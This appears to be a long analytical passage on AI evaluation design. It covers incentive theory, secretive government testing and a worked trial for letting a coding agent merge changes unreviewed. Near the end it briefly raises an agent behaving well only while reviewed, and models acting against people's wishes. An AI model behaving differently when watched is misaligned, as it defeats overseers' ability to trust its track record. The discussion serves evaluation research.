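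Zero Energy does not show that Britain had to stop testing for bias. The institute's plans already included cyber-attacks in 2023, when its remit was much wider, so it could have built the same range without narrowing its remit. The case for the narrower remit depends on whether bias tests would have taken people or money away from this work, and the government has not published figures that would settle that.

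### Secret testing in the United States

The American government's questions are harder to judge because it has kept many of them secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading AI models in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. The government handed over 132 pages of records in September, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little.

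On October 30 the White House's cyber office refused to release any of 30 further records, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records included the seven-page framework itself. The nonprofit had also asked what legal authority the government had and for the names of the "trusted partners".

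Some secrecy is reasonable. The British institute keeps details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot manipulate its tests, and a detailed account of a successful cyber-attack could help criminals. But the institute could publish Zero Energy's purpose, conditions and success rates without explaining how to repeat the attacks. The American government could publish which risks it tests for and what result would lead it to ask for a delay. The framework may contain excellent questions, but outsiders cannot tell whether any of its results would change a decision.

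Political pressure on the testers makes this more worrying. The American centre has been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The White House may only want faster advice about dangerous models. But if it told the centre to drop an embarrassing question from a secret framework, the public would probably not find out.

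## The incentives behind the cases compared

Few of the evaluators and forecasters in the earlier cases faced open political pressure, and most chose easy-to-score questions without anyone telling them to. An economic model from 1991 explains how this can happen even when everyone involved is honest and hardworking.

### A worker with two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study an employer who can measure some of a worker's tasks better than others. They begin with a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics thought they would drill the basic skills the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

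An evaluator is in a similar position. Let $a$ be effort on scorable work, such as running an automatic benchmark, and $b$ effort on relevant work, such as finding out what a regulator needs to know. Suppose the evaluator's cost of effort is:

$$C(a,b) = \tfrac12(a^2+b^2) + \tfrac12 ab$$

The last term makes the tasks compete, because effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly. If the two kinds of work earn $p_a$ and $p_b$ per unit, the evaluator does more of each until another unit costs as much as it earns. This gives $p_a = a + \tfrac12 b$ and $p_b = b + \tfrac12 a$, so:

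$$a = \tfrac43\left(p_a - \tfrac12 p_b\right), \qquad b = \tfrac43\left(p_b - \tfrac12 p_a\right)$$

Nobody can score the decision-relevant work, so people need another reason to do it, such as curiosity or professional pride. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without extra pay, an assumption simpler models usually leave out.

Suppose the sponsor values the work at $a + 3b$:

| Reward for scorable work | Reward for relevant work | Scorable work | Relevant work | Benefit to the sponsor |
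|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

When the reward for scorable work rises from 1 to 1.5, the evaluator's total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67, but the sponsor's benefit falls. Cutting the reward for relevant work by the same amount reduces that benefit much more, because the evaluator stops doing relevant work.

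The sponsor does best in the last row, where it makes scorable work less attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder who rushes to earn the bonus may neglect details that the homeowner can't easily check. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality better, so their contracts often reward punctuality.

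The last row also shows a limit of the example. The formula gives the first unit the same value as the tenth, so it implies that the sponsor should want no scorable work at all. In practice, a forecasting programme needs some scored questions to tell good forecasters from bad ones, so the first few would be very valuable.

### When the result fails

Raising the reward for scorable work by one unit increases scorable work by 1.33 units and reduces relevant work by 0.67 units. The sponsor therefore loses only if it values a unit of relevant work more than twice as highly as a unit of scorable work.

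Effort on one task must also make the other harder. If the last term in the cost formula were −½ab, effort on one task would instead make the other easier, and raising the reward for scorable work from 1 to 1.5 would increase relevant work from 2 to 2.33. This could happen if evaluators learned what to ask in expert interviews by building an automatic test.

The example also has only one sponsor, whereas real evaluators may have to please an employer, a funder and a conference at once.

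*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) supports the basic prediction with an experiment in five Chinese factories. Workers making clocks, alarms and GPS devices sometimes received a bonus for quantity, worth about 40% of their base pay. Managers could not tell who had made a faulty item, but the researchers secretly hired inspectors who could. The bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. In the published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) report that the trade-off between quantity and quality was statistically significant only among workers whose base pay was a flat rate, since those on piece rates already had a reason to work fast.

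Other evidence is mixed. The 2015 paper cites trials in Kenya and India in which performance pay for teachers improved the results it rewarded without harming others. It also cites an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, which found no loss of quality on tasks where managers could observe it. People may therefore be more likely to neglect unrewarded work when nobody can see the neglect. A benchmark designer whose readers look only at the final score is more like the clockmakers whose faults nobody could trace.

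Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) apply the 1991 model to AI benchmarks in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*. A designer decides how much each test item counts, and an AI developer then spends money where it expects to raise its score. For a single item that the developer can improve in one way, the best weight is:

$$v = \frac{xw}{x + rs}$$

Here $w$ is the item's value to society, $x$ is how easily effort improves performance, $s$ is the noise in the score and $r$ is how much the developer dislikes risk. Suppose $x$ is 1 for two unrelated items. An item worth 3 with a noise term ($rs$) of 5 gets a weight of 0.5, while an item worth 1 with no noise gets a weight of 1. A designer who cares only about society might therefore give the less valuable item twice the weight, because a developer is reluctant to invest in improvements that may not show up in a noisy score.

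The researchers also compared a popular set of test items with what 1,500 workers wanted from AI. In one comparison, each of the 52 mathematics items matched what workers wanted less closely than at least one general-knowledge item did. But the researchers used an AI model to link items to kinds of work, and they did not observe any developer changing its priorities.

Lowering the cost of scorable work can have the same effect as raising the reward for it. In the two-task example, cutting the cost of each unit by 0.5 changes the evaluator's choices exactly as raising its reward by 0.5 does. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models machine-learning contests in which AI has lowered the cost of mechanical work that raises scores, and entrants do too much of it at the expense of the creative work that the organiser values. Evaluators could therefore start drifting towards scorable questions without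 anyone changing what they reward.

### Campbell's law

The two-task model assumes that the score stays uncorrupted. Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in the 1970s, drops this assumption. It holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is meant to track.

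Campbell described a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores improved. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. He also described police departments that wanted to solve a higher share of crimes. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed.

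By this reasoning, a number is most trustworthy when no decision depends on it. Campbell trusted Chicago's vote counts less than its census figures because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, even though the city guarded its votes much more carefully. Jared Kaplan similarly worried that developers would game a limit on perplexity.

People have a strong reason to corrupt a test that can stop a release, which is a problem for anyone who wants decision-relevant tests. The contamination of SWE-bench Verified may not be an example of this, because its tasks came from public code, which developers could have included in training without meaning to cheat.

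Campbell called this evidence mostly anecdotal. He also noted that some official statistics, including the American cost-of-living index, had remained fairly resistant to corruption, so his law is better understood as a tendency.

### Porter on institutions under attack

Institutions may also choose numbers to defend themselves. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Porter (1996) argues that a profession insists on impersonal rules when outsiders do not trust its judgement.

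Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. From 1936, the law required the benefits of its flood-control projects to exceed their costs. Electricity companies and railways, which saw some of these projects as unfair competition, attacked the Corps' figures and forced it to explain its methods. The Corps also fought the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, over a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice of agency was to depend on the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits. The two agencies measured these benefits differently and reached contradictory results. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust* adds that small and large farmers manipulated the competing analyses. After more than a decade of public fighting, uniform rules seemed the only way to avoid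 a repeat.

American accountants had a similar experience. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of their leaders argued that a company's figures could mislead investors unless an expert interpreted them. Regulators wanted standard categories anyway, and the profession set up its own standards board to stop the government from dictating everything.

IARPA was in a similar position when it chose questions whose scores the losing teams could not dispute. OpenAI's rule that a risk needs a reliable test before it gets a formal threshold fits the same pattern, though the company may just have wanted a threshold that worked. Porter accepts that researchers also had good scientific reasons for using statistics.

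Numbers protect institutions less when critics object to the subject itself. The Policy Analysis Market would have produced precise prices, and that precision made a contract on an assassination more shocking. Britain's AI institute had exact figures for biased career advice, but the government still dropped bias from the institute's remit. Porter's account therefore helps to explain why institutions prefer scorable questions, but not why they avoid controversial ones.

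### The eight cases side by side

| Case | Who chose the questions | What the choice brought | What they left out | Apparent cost | What people tried instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence forecasting | IARPA and the market's administrators | Quick scores that nobody could dispute | Choices facing a named official | Very few reports cited the forecasts | Asking policy partners what they needed |
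| Public forecasting platforms | Users, within each site's rules | Traders, points and easy resolution | Many of the harms that worried experts had in mind | Popular questions told forecasters little about extinction risk | Interviews with experts |
| Outcomes decades away | Forecasting researchers | Immediate scores for predicting other people's forecasts | A check against the outcome | Agreement could hide shared errors | Clusters of short-run questions and repeated surveys |
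| 445 language-model benchmarks | Mostly academic designers | Cheap marking and easy comparison | Realistic tasks and evidence of validity | Scores that are hard to interpret and can reward guessing | Penalties for wrong answers and judges that check sources |
| SWE-bench Verified | Its designers, then OpenAI | Automatic marking of real repairs | Whether maintainers would accept the code | Scores about 24 points too high as a guide to acceptance | Tasks and requirements written by maintainers |
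| Biological weapons tests | AI developers and their contractors | Results before a release date | Practical work by novices | Saturated tests that could not rule out danger | An eight-week laboratory trial |
| Automated AI research | AI developers | Thresholds linked to available tests | Some abilities relevant to losing control | Heavy reliance on judgement and a weak staff survey | Capability indexes, perplexity and outside assessors |
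| Politically exposed questions | Politicians and officials | Less public criticism | Policy markets and some tests for bias | Less evidence for some policy and purchasing decisions | Specialised security tests |

The judgements of harm in each case are rough. For example, analysts might have ignored the intelligence forecasts even if the questions had been better. The forecasts about distant outcomes are also unusual, because their designers knew the questions were hard to score and were looking for a way to ask them anyway.

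### Where the incentives differ

Marking costs matter most for benchmarks. An organisation can sometimes reduce them by doing more work in advance, as FrontierCode's maintainers did when they wrote detailed tasks that a computer could mark. More money alone would not have made the biological laboratory trial fast enough to inform a release.

Slow resolution is a different problem. Scoring a forecast of human extinction in 2100 would take almost no work, but the score would come too late to give the forecaster an incentive to think carefully today. Reciprocal scoring provides that incentive, though it rewards agreement with other forecasters rather than accuracy.

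Political exposure lowers the reward for relevant work, as in the third row of the two-task example. An official who fears an outcry may drop a question completely, even if asking it would take little effort.

Outside evaluators such as METR depend on the companies they assess for access, which may steer them towards questions that will not offend those companies. Such questions are not necessarily the easiest to score.

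Several of these incentives can operate together, which makes it hard to say which one influenced a particular test. For example, a developer testing whether a model can automate research faces high costs, slow feedback and a commercial reason to prefer a reassuring answer.

### Other explanations

Evaluators may choose scorable questions because they are careful scientists. Haupt and colleagues' formula shows that this choice can be rational even for someone who cares only about the public benefit. Scientific care explains the intelligence tournament well, since the tournament needed fair scores to compare methods. It is a less convincing explanation for the 445 benchmarks, because careful designers would usually estimate how much of a difference between models was due to chance, and few of the benchmarks' designers did.

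In other cases, there may be no valid measure, which probably explains much of the difficulty with forecasts of extinction and tests of automated research. Forecasters can sometimes break a vague question into scorable pieces. *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*, an article reposted on a web forum, attributes one way of doing this to Steven Rieber, who oversaw forecasting at IARPA. To learn whether China is becoming more aggressive, forecasters can estimate how likely China would be to seize an island by a certain date if it were becoming more aggressive, and how likely if it were not.

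Suppose forecasters put the chance of a seizure at 12% if there is greater aggression and 3% if there isn't, and an official initially thinks greater aggression is as likely as not. A seizure would raise the official's estimate of greater aggression to 80%, but no seizure would lower it only to about 48%. The method makes the vague question partly scorable, but the most likely outcome, no seizure, provides very little information. The method also depends on the 12% and 3% estimates, which nobody can check directly.

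A lack of measures can't explain every case. METR found out whether maintainers would accept AI-written code by asking four of them. Britain's institute had tested a model for bias before the government narrowed its remit.

Decision-makers may share the blame if they do not say what they are deciding. The Swift Centre's director found that senior officials often did not know which risks to look at. The CIA's *Limits of Prediction* places some responsibility on analysts and argues that they should teach officials how analysis can help with policy problems. Officials and analysts may both think that connecting analysis to policy decisions is not their job.

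This explanation fits the American prediction market well, since it had no clear user. It also fits the contrast between most academic benchmarks and Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had stated the decision it needed to make, and it paid for expert red-teaming and an uplift trial as well as automatic tests. But Anthropic also had more money than most academics and more to lose from a mistake, so the comparison can't show that stating the decision produced the better tests.

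Finally, some tests were relevant until models became too capable for them, as happened with Anthropic's AI research tasks. The people who wrote such tests had not necessarily made a mistake.

SWE-bench Verified fits this account only in part. It stopped separating the best models, but its hidden tests had never checked whether maintainers wanted the code. OpenAI first recommended a successor scored the same way, which is consistent with a preference for easy scoring. The arrival of FrontierCode, with its much more demanding tasks, is evidence against a steady drift towards easy scoring.

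### Change over time and evidence of cause

Most of the cases, including the intelligence tournament, the forecasting platforms and the benchmark review, show only which questions people selected, not whether their choices changed.

The clearest changes are that the British institute moved away from testing for bias and its American counterpart reportedly stopped publishing propaganda tests. Both moved away from controversial questions rather than towards ones that are easier to score, though politics may not be the reason.

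Anthropic reported more biological tests, while OpenAI wrote less about its own. Only weak evidence showed a growing gap between SWE-bench scores and maintainers' judgements. No one has applied the definition of drift strictly in any of the eight cases, which would require sorting questions from several years by the same rules.

Evidence about causes is even scarcer. The best of it comes from the cancellation of the Policy Analysis Market, though the outcry may not have been the only cause.

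Randomised experiments, such as the one in Chinese factories and the 2021 test of reciprocal scoring, show that rewards change how people work. But those workers and forecasters did not choose their tasks. An experiment on drift towards easy-to-score questions would have to vary the rewards for question writers and compare the questions they write.

McCaslin and colleagues offered every interviewee the chance to win prizes for the most valuable questions, so they had no comparison group. Manifold's past payments to question creators might provide better evidence, because researchers could compare what the same people asked before, during and after the scheme. However, people who stayed on the site throughout might not be typical.

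## How to choose questions by starting from the decision

Whatever causes drift towards easy questions, evaluators can guard against it by agreeing what a result is for before they choose how to measure it. They can do this in six steps:

1. Name the decision and the person who will make it.
2. List the actions that person could take.
3. State what finding would lead them to a different action.
4. Pick the cheapest measure that could produce that finding.
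5. If the measure is a proxy, check it against the real outcome.
6. Fix in advance when to stop using it.

A team that starts by looking for an easy-to-score measure will probably find a benchmark and only then look for a decision it might inform.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plans its data collection in a similar way. Its *Guidance on Systematic Planning Using the Data Quality Objectives Process* (2006) has seven steps, which include identifying the decision-makers, listing the alternatives and setting limits on how often each kind of wrong decision may occur. The planning team chooses how to collect data only at the last step, when it looks for an economical plan that stays within those limits.

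In one of the guidance's examples, an incinerator company must send each load of ash either to an ordinary landfill or to a more expensive one for hazardous waste. A pilot study found that levels of cadmium, a toxic metal, varied a lot between loads but little within each load. The company therefore decided to test every load before it left. A yearly average would have been cheaper but would not have shown where to send any particular load.

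EPA reports that organisations found the process helpful for communication and for designing studies, which is good evidence that it is workable. The guidance does not compare these organisations with others that planned differently, so it is weak evidence that the process improves decisions.

Some AI researchers want evaluators to publish this kind of plan. Reuel and colleagues want each report to explain which decisions its results inform and which outcomes would trigger an action, such as delaying a release. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* proposes an earlier step, in which an organisation turns people's vague concerns into specific, observable things. For example, a hospital that wants a "safe" note-taking tool might measure how often the tool's notes leave out a drug allergy.

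### Letting a coding agent merge its own changes

Suppose a company's head of engineering has to decide whether an AI coding agent may merge changes without human review. The options are to keep reviewing every change, let the agent merge only low-risk changes without review, or stop reviewing its work.

If a review takes half an hour and a serious fault takes 50 hours to repair, reviewing saves time only if it catches a serious fault in more than 1% of changes (0.5/50). The head would therefore stop reviewing given good evidence that at most 1% of the agent's changes had serious faults.

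The cheapest measure that could show this is probably a careful review of a run of the agent's real changes. If a share $p$ of changes is seriously faulty, the chance that $n$ changes are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, a clean run must have no more than a 5% chance of happening when $p$ is 1%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

The team therefore needs about 300 clean changes. A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. If something has not happened in $n$ cases, and $n$ is above 30, the upper limit for its rate is about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

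| Result of careful review | Upper limit for the rate of serious faults (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 changes, no serious fault | 3.0% |
| 300 changes, no serious fault | 1.0% |
| 300 changes, one serious fault | 1.6% |
| 3,000 changes, no serious fault | 0.1% |

After 100 clean changes, the agent could still be making three times as many serious faults as the head can accept. But requiring 300 clean changes in a row would often reject good agents. An agent with a true fault rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing.

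The 300 changes also have to resemble the ones the agent will merge later, since 300 corrections to documentation are weak evidence of how it handles payment code. The figure of 300 assumes that reviewers catch every serious fault. If they catch only 80%, the team needs about 375 clean changes.

Some statisticians object to basing the decision on an upper limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that deliberately cautious limits can backfire in later decision calculations, and that using all the available information is better. After 200 clean changes, the upper limit is still 1.5%, so the head would keep reviewing. But if the head had initially thought every possible fault rate equally likely, the expected rate would now be about 0.5%, and ending review would already save time on the figures given earlier. The objection is a good one when the harm from a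 fault is known and modest. If a fault could expose customers' medical records, the head has more reason to use the stricter upper limit.

### What Vercel found

The web-hosting company Vercel faced a similar decision about a code repository that receives more than 400 pull requests a week. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from April 2026, reports that people had been approving over half of them without comment. The company built an AI classifier to label each change as high or low risk. Vercel at first only recorded the labels, then showed them to engineers, and finally let low-risk changes merge without human approval. Changes to payments, security and other sensitive areas still needed a person's approval.

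Vercel later reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review. The company puts the upper limit for the revert rate at 0.6%, below its safety threshold of 1%. Its method is slightly more cautious than the rule of three, which gives 0.45%. People reviewed another 513 low-risk changes anyway, and Vercel later reverted two of those.

The result is encouraging, but reverts are only a proxy for serious faults. An engineer who finds a fault may fix it with a new change instead of a revert, and a security hole that nobody notices won't lead to a revert. Engineers could also still ask for a review, so they may have skipped it only when they felt sure of their work. The account also comes from Vercel, which sells AI tools. Vercel could check the proxy by having experienced engineers search a random sample of the changes for serious faults a few months after they were merged.

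Human review was also imperfect. Only one deployment during the experiment caused an incident and had to be undone. It included a change that the classifier had labelled high risk and a person had approved. A company should therefore compare an agent's record with what its human reviewers actually catch.

Vercel also decided in advance what would end the experiment. One trigger was a revert rate above 5.1%, three times the usual rate. That trigger is much looser than the 1% safety threshold, so it might have caught a disaster but missed a moderate rise in faults.

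### What a benchmark score would tell the same team

An 80% score on SWE-bench Verified means an agent passed the hidden tests on 400 of 500 tasks. It does not show how many of those 400 changes contain a serious fault. Counting the rejections in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) would not give that number either, because maintainers rejected some changes over style. Even a perfect score would show only that the agent would probably fail the hidden tests on fewer than 0.6% of similar tasks. The head of engineering needs to know about serious faults in the company's own code, so no score on this benchmark would justify ending review.

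A benchmark could still help decide which agents are worth a trial, since reviewing 300 changes at half an hour each takes 150 hours per agent. Chou and colleagues describe an "evidence ladder", in which organisations use cheap tests to screen ideas and save live trials for promising ones. A screening test does not need to estimate the fault rate precisely, as long as it rarely rejects good agents. Chou and colleagues also describe shadow tests, in which a new system works on the same live tasks as the current one but users see only the current system's output. In a shadow test, the agent could write changes alongside the company's programmers before it merged anything.

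Counting faults becomes impractical when the harm is very rare. If no more than one change in 100,000 may delete a customer's data, the team would need about 300,000 changes without a deletion to show that the agent meets that limit. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes a similar calculation by the RAND Corporation, which found that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For harms this rare, the head should restrict what the agent can do, for example by denying it access to customer data, and test whether the restriction works.

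The trial of 300 changes should also be repeated when conditions change, for example when there is a new version of the model or a new kind of work. Chou and colleagues give the example of a two-week experiment that covers routine debugging, after which users start asking the agent to move code from one system to another. Statisticians can adjust for a change in how common each task is, but not for a task the experiment never included. Deciding in advance when to run a new trial also makes it harder to keep a test merely because it gives flattering results.

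### Mixed portfolios and expert judgement

A single count of faults will not cover everything an organisation needs to know. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) recommend combining several kinds of measurement. To study misinformation, for example, researchers can check a model's output for false claims, but they need experiments with people to learn who believes those claims, and studies of the wider world to learn how they spread.

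This is sensible advice, but there is little evidence for mixed portfolios. Nobody has compared evaluators who used one with evaluators who spent the same money on a single good measure. Anthropic's mix of tests for Claude Opus 4 is encouraging, but it is only one case.

If expert judgement had its own budget, it would not have to compete for money with work that is easier to score. There is fairly good evidence that experts notice problems that automatic tests miss, since maintainers found serious errors in code that had passed. But experts can forecast poorly, as the virologists did for the Active Site trial. An organisation with a limited budget would probably do better to pay experts to inspect a model's work than to pay them to predict its effects.

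Even automatic testing can be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models, even though two companies waived theirs, and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the other models. Without a protected budget, an organisation could easily cut experts' time first.

### Written assumptions

The trial of the coding agent is informative only if reviewers notice serious faults, later changes resemble earlier ones, and the agent behaves the same way when nobody is checking. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that AI developers publish and defend such assumptions whenever they use evaluations to argue that a model is safe. Outside experts would review the arguments, and regulators could halt development if tests revealed unacceptable danger or the developer failed to justify its assumptions.

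The proposal lists three assumptions behind tests of existing models:

- Evaluators have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous task either.
- Evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability, for instance by giving it better tools or extra training.

The second assumption can fail if a model can cause the same harm another way. For example, a model that cannot find a new software flaw might still break into a company by tricking an employee into revealing a password. Forecasting what future models will be able to do requires seven further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act on them.

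*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why the third assumption is also fragile. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Success proves that a model has an ability, but a model that fails might succeed under other conditions, so evaluations set a lower bound on what a model can do, not an upper one.

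The rule of three is still useful for putting an upper bound on how often an agent makes serious faults in ordinary work under the trial's conditions. The bound doesn't cover the damage the agent could do if an attacker manipulated it, or if it behaved well only while people were reviewing its work.

Barnett and Thiergart wrote both papers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They think developers cannot currently justify several of the assumptions, especially for models that might act against people's wishes. A regulator that applied the proposal strictly might therefore have to halt much of advanced AI development immediately. That could be the right response to large gaps in knowledge, but it could also stop models that are safe. A regulator could instead require developers to publish their assumptions without making a halt automatic.

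Neither paper tests whether written assumptions lead to better decisions, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Weidinger and colleagues report that Model Cards, a template for describing AI models, encouraged developers to publish separate results for different groups of people. However, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that filling in a checklist is not enough to show that the evidence about a system supports how an institution uses it.

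### Independent question-setters

The same paper recommends independent assessment where the consequences are severe, people dispute the assumptions, or an institution's incentives make its own review hard to trust. A company deciding how to review its code could often manage without outside assessors, but all three conditions apply to tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

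Barnett and Thiergart suggest that outsiders test a model first, that the developer then run its own tests, and that the outsiders review those tests and follow up. Going first would let outsiders choose their questions before seeing which ones the developer preferred. They would need the same access to the model as the developer's staff, which the assessors now embedded at AI companies are not guaranteed.

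Some of the evidence for independent bodies comes from road safety. In 1966, the United States passed a law that led to a national agency for vehicle safety. Weidinger and colleagues cite the agency's estimate that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012. They also describe how the questions changed. The car industry first concentrated on drivers' mistakes, then on protecting the people inside the car, and European rules later covered pedestrians and cyclists too.

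But the estimate includes years before the agency existed, and the agency could enforce standards as well as test cars, so we can't tell from the figures how much independent testing achieved by itself. An AI evaluator without legal powers might choose excellent questions and still have little effect.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring has the clearest success story. After covid vaccines came into use, reports to an American database helped researchers discover cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Weidinger and colleagues say this led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

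We have good reason to expect similar surprises from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Monitoring can also improve pre-release tests. For example, if it shows that people often misunderstand working AI-written code, evaluators can start testing whether the code is easy to read.

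*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that the field lacks robust monitoring procedures and reporting templates. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined AI incidents from 2020 to 2026 and, in 77.1% of them, found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires. Some companies may monitor privately, and the Act came into force only in 2024, so this figure does not show that 77.1% of companies fail to monitor. The study also rated as compliant 87.5% of the incidents that companies detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. This comparison is partly circular, because a company that detects an incident through its own monitoring has shown that it monitors.

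A company has to decide before release what to record. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that information about failures and usage may be impossible to recover later. Usage data is needed to interpret the failures, because ten serious faults would be alarming among 500 merged changes but much less so among 50,000. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots and other physical AI systems, notes that a clean record may reflect limited use, incomplete reporting or chance, and recommends recording near misses as well as accidents.

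*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers watch for changes in the system while hospitals and other users watch for effects on safety. They would need to share data, which privacy rules and incompatible records can make difficult.

Monitoring suits the coding agent because the head of engineering can bring back human review after a bad week. It is much less useful when the first failure could be catastrophic.

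### What the procedure costs

Starting from the decision can be slow. Vercel's engineers produce 300 changes in less than a week, but a team whose agent makes ten changes a week would need 30 weeks to reach that number. By then, a new model might have replaced the one being tested.

The results are also harder to compare. If one company counts every security flaw as serious and another counts only faults that shut down its service, readers can't tell from their figures which agent is better. Public benchmarks are more useful for comparing agents.

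Decision-makers may use their judgement to tailor the question to the answer they want. A head of engineering who has promised the board savings from AI could define "serious" narrowly, choose easy changes or repeat the trial until an agent passes. An agent with a fault rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of producing 300 clean changes. If the company tries five such agents, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. The head can make such bias harder by writing down the definition, the sample and the number of attempts beforehand, and by letting someone else judge the faults. But these steps don't help if the head chooses a question that is too convenient, such as whether the agent breaks the software, while customers are more worried about their privacy.

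The paperwork can also become a burden. Chou and colleagues disagreed about how much structure to require before an experiment. Some wanted teams to state their hypotheses or draw diagrams of cause and effect, while others feared false precision and careless answers from annoyed coworkers. One compromise was to ask for a little information in exchange for something useful, such as an automatic calculation of how many users a test needs.

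A strict version of the procedure would also exclude questions that nobody yet knows how to use. Evaluators may find a new danger only by exploring a model without a particular decision in mind, and the interviews used to build conditional trees produced questions that forecasting platforms had missed. It therefore makes sense to reserve part of the budget for exploration, although there is little evidence about how much.
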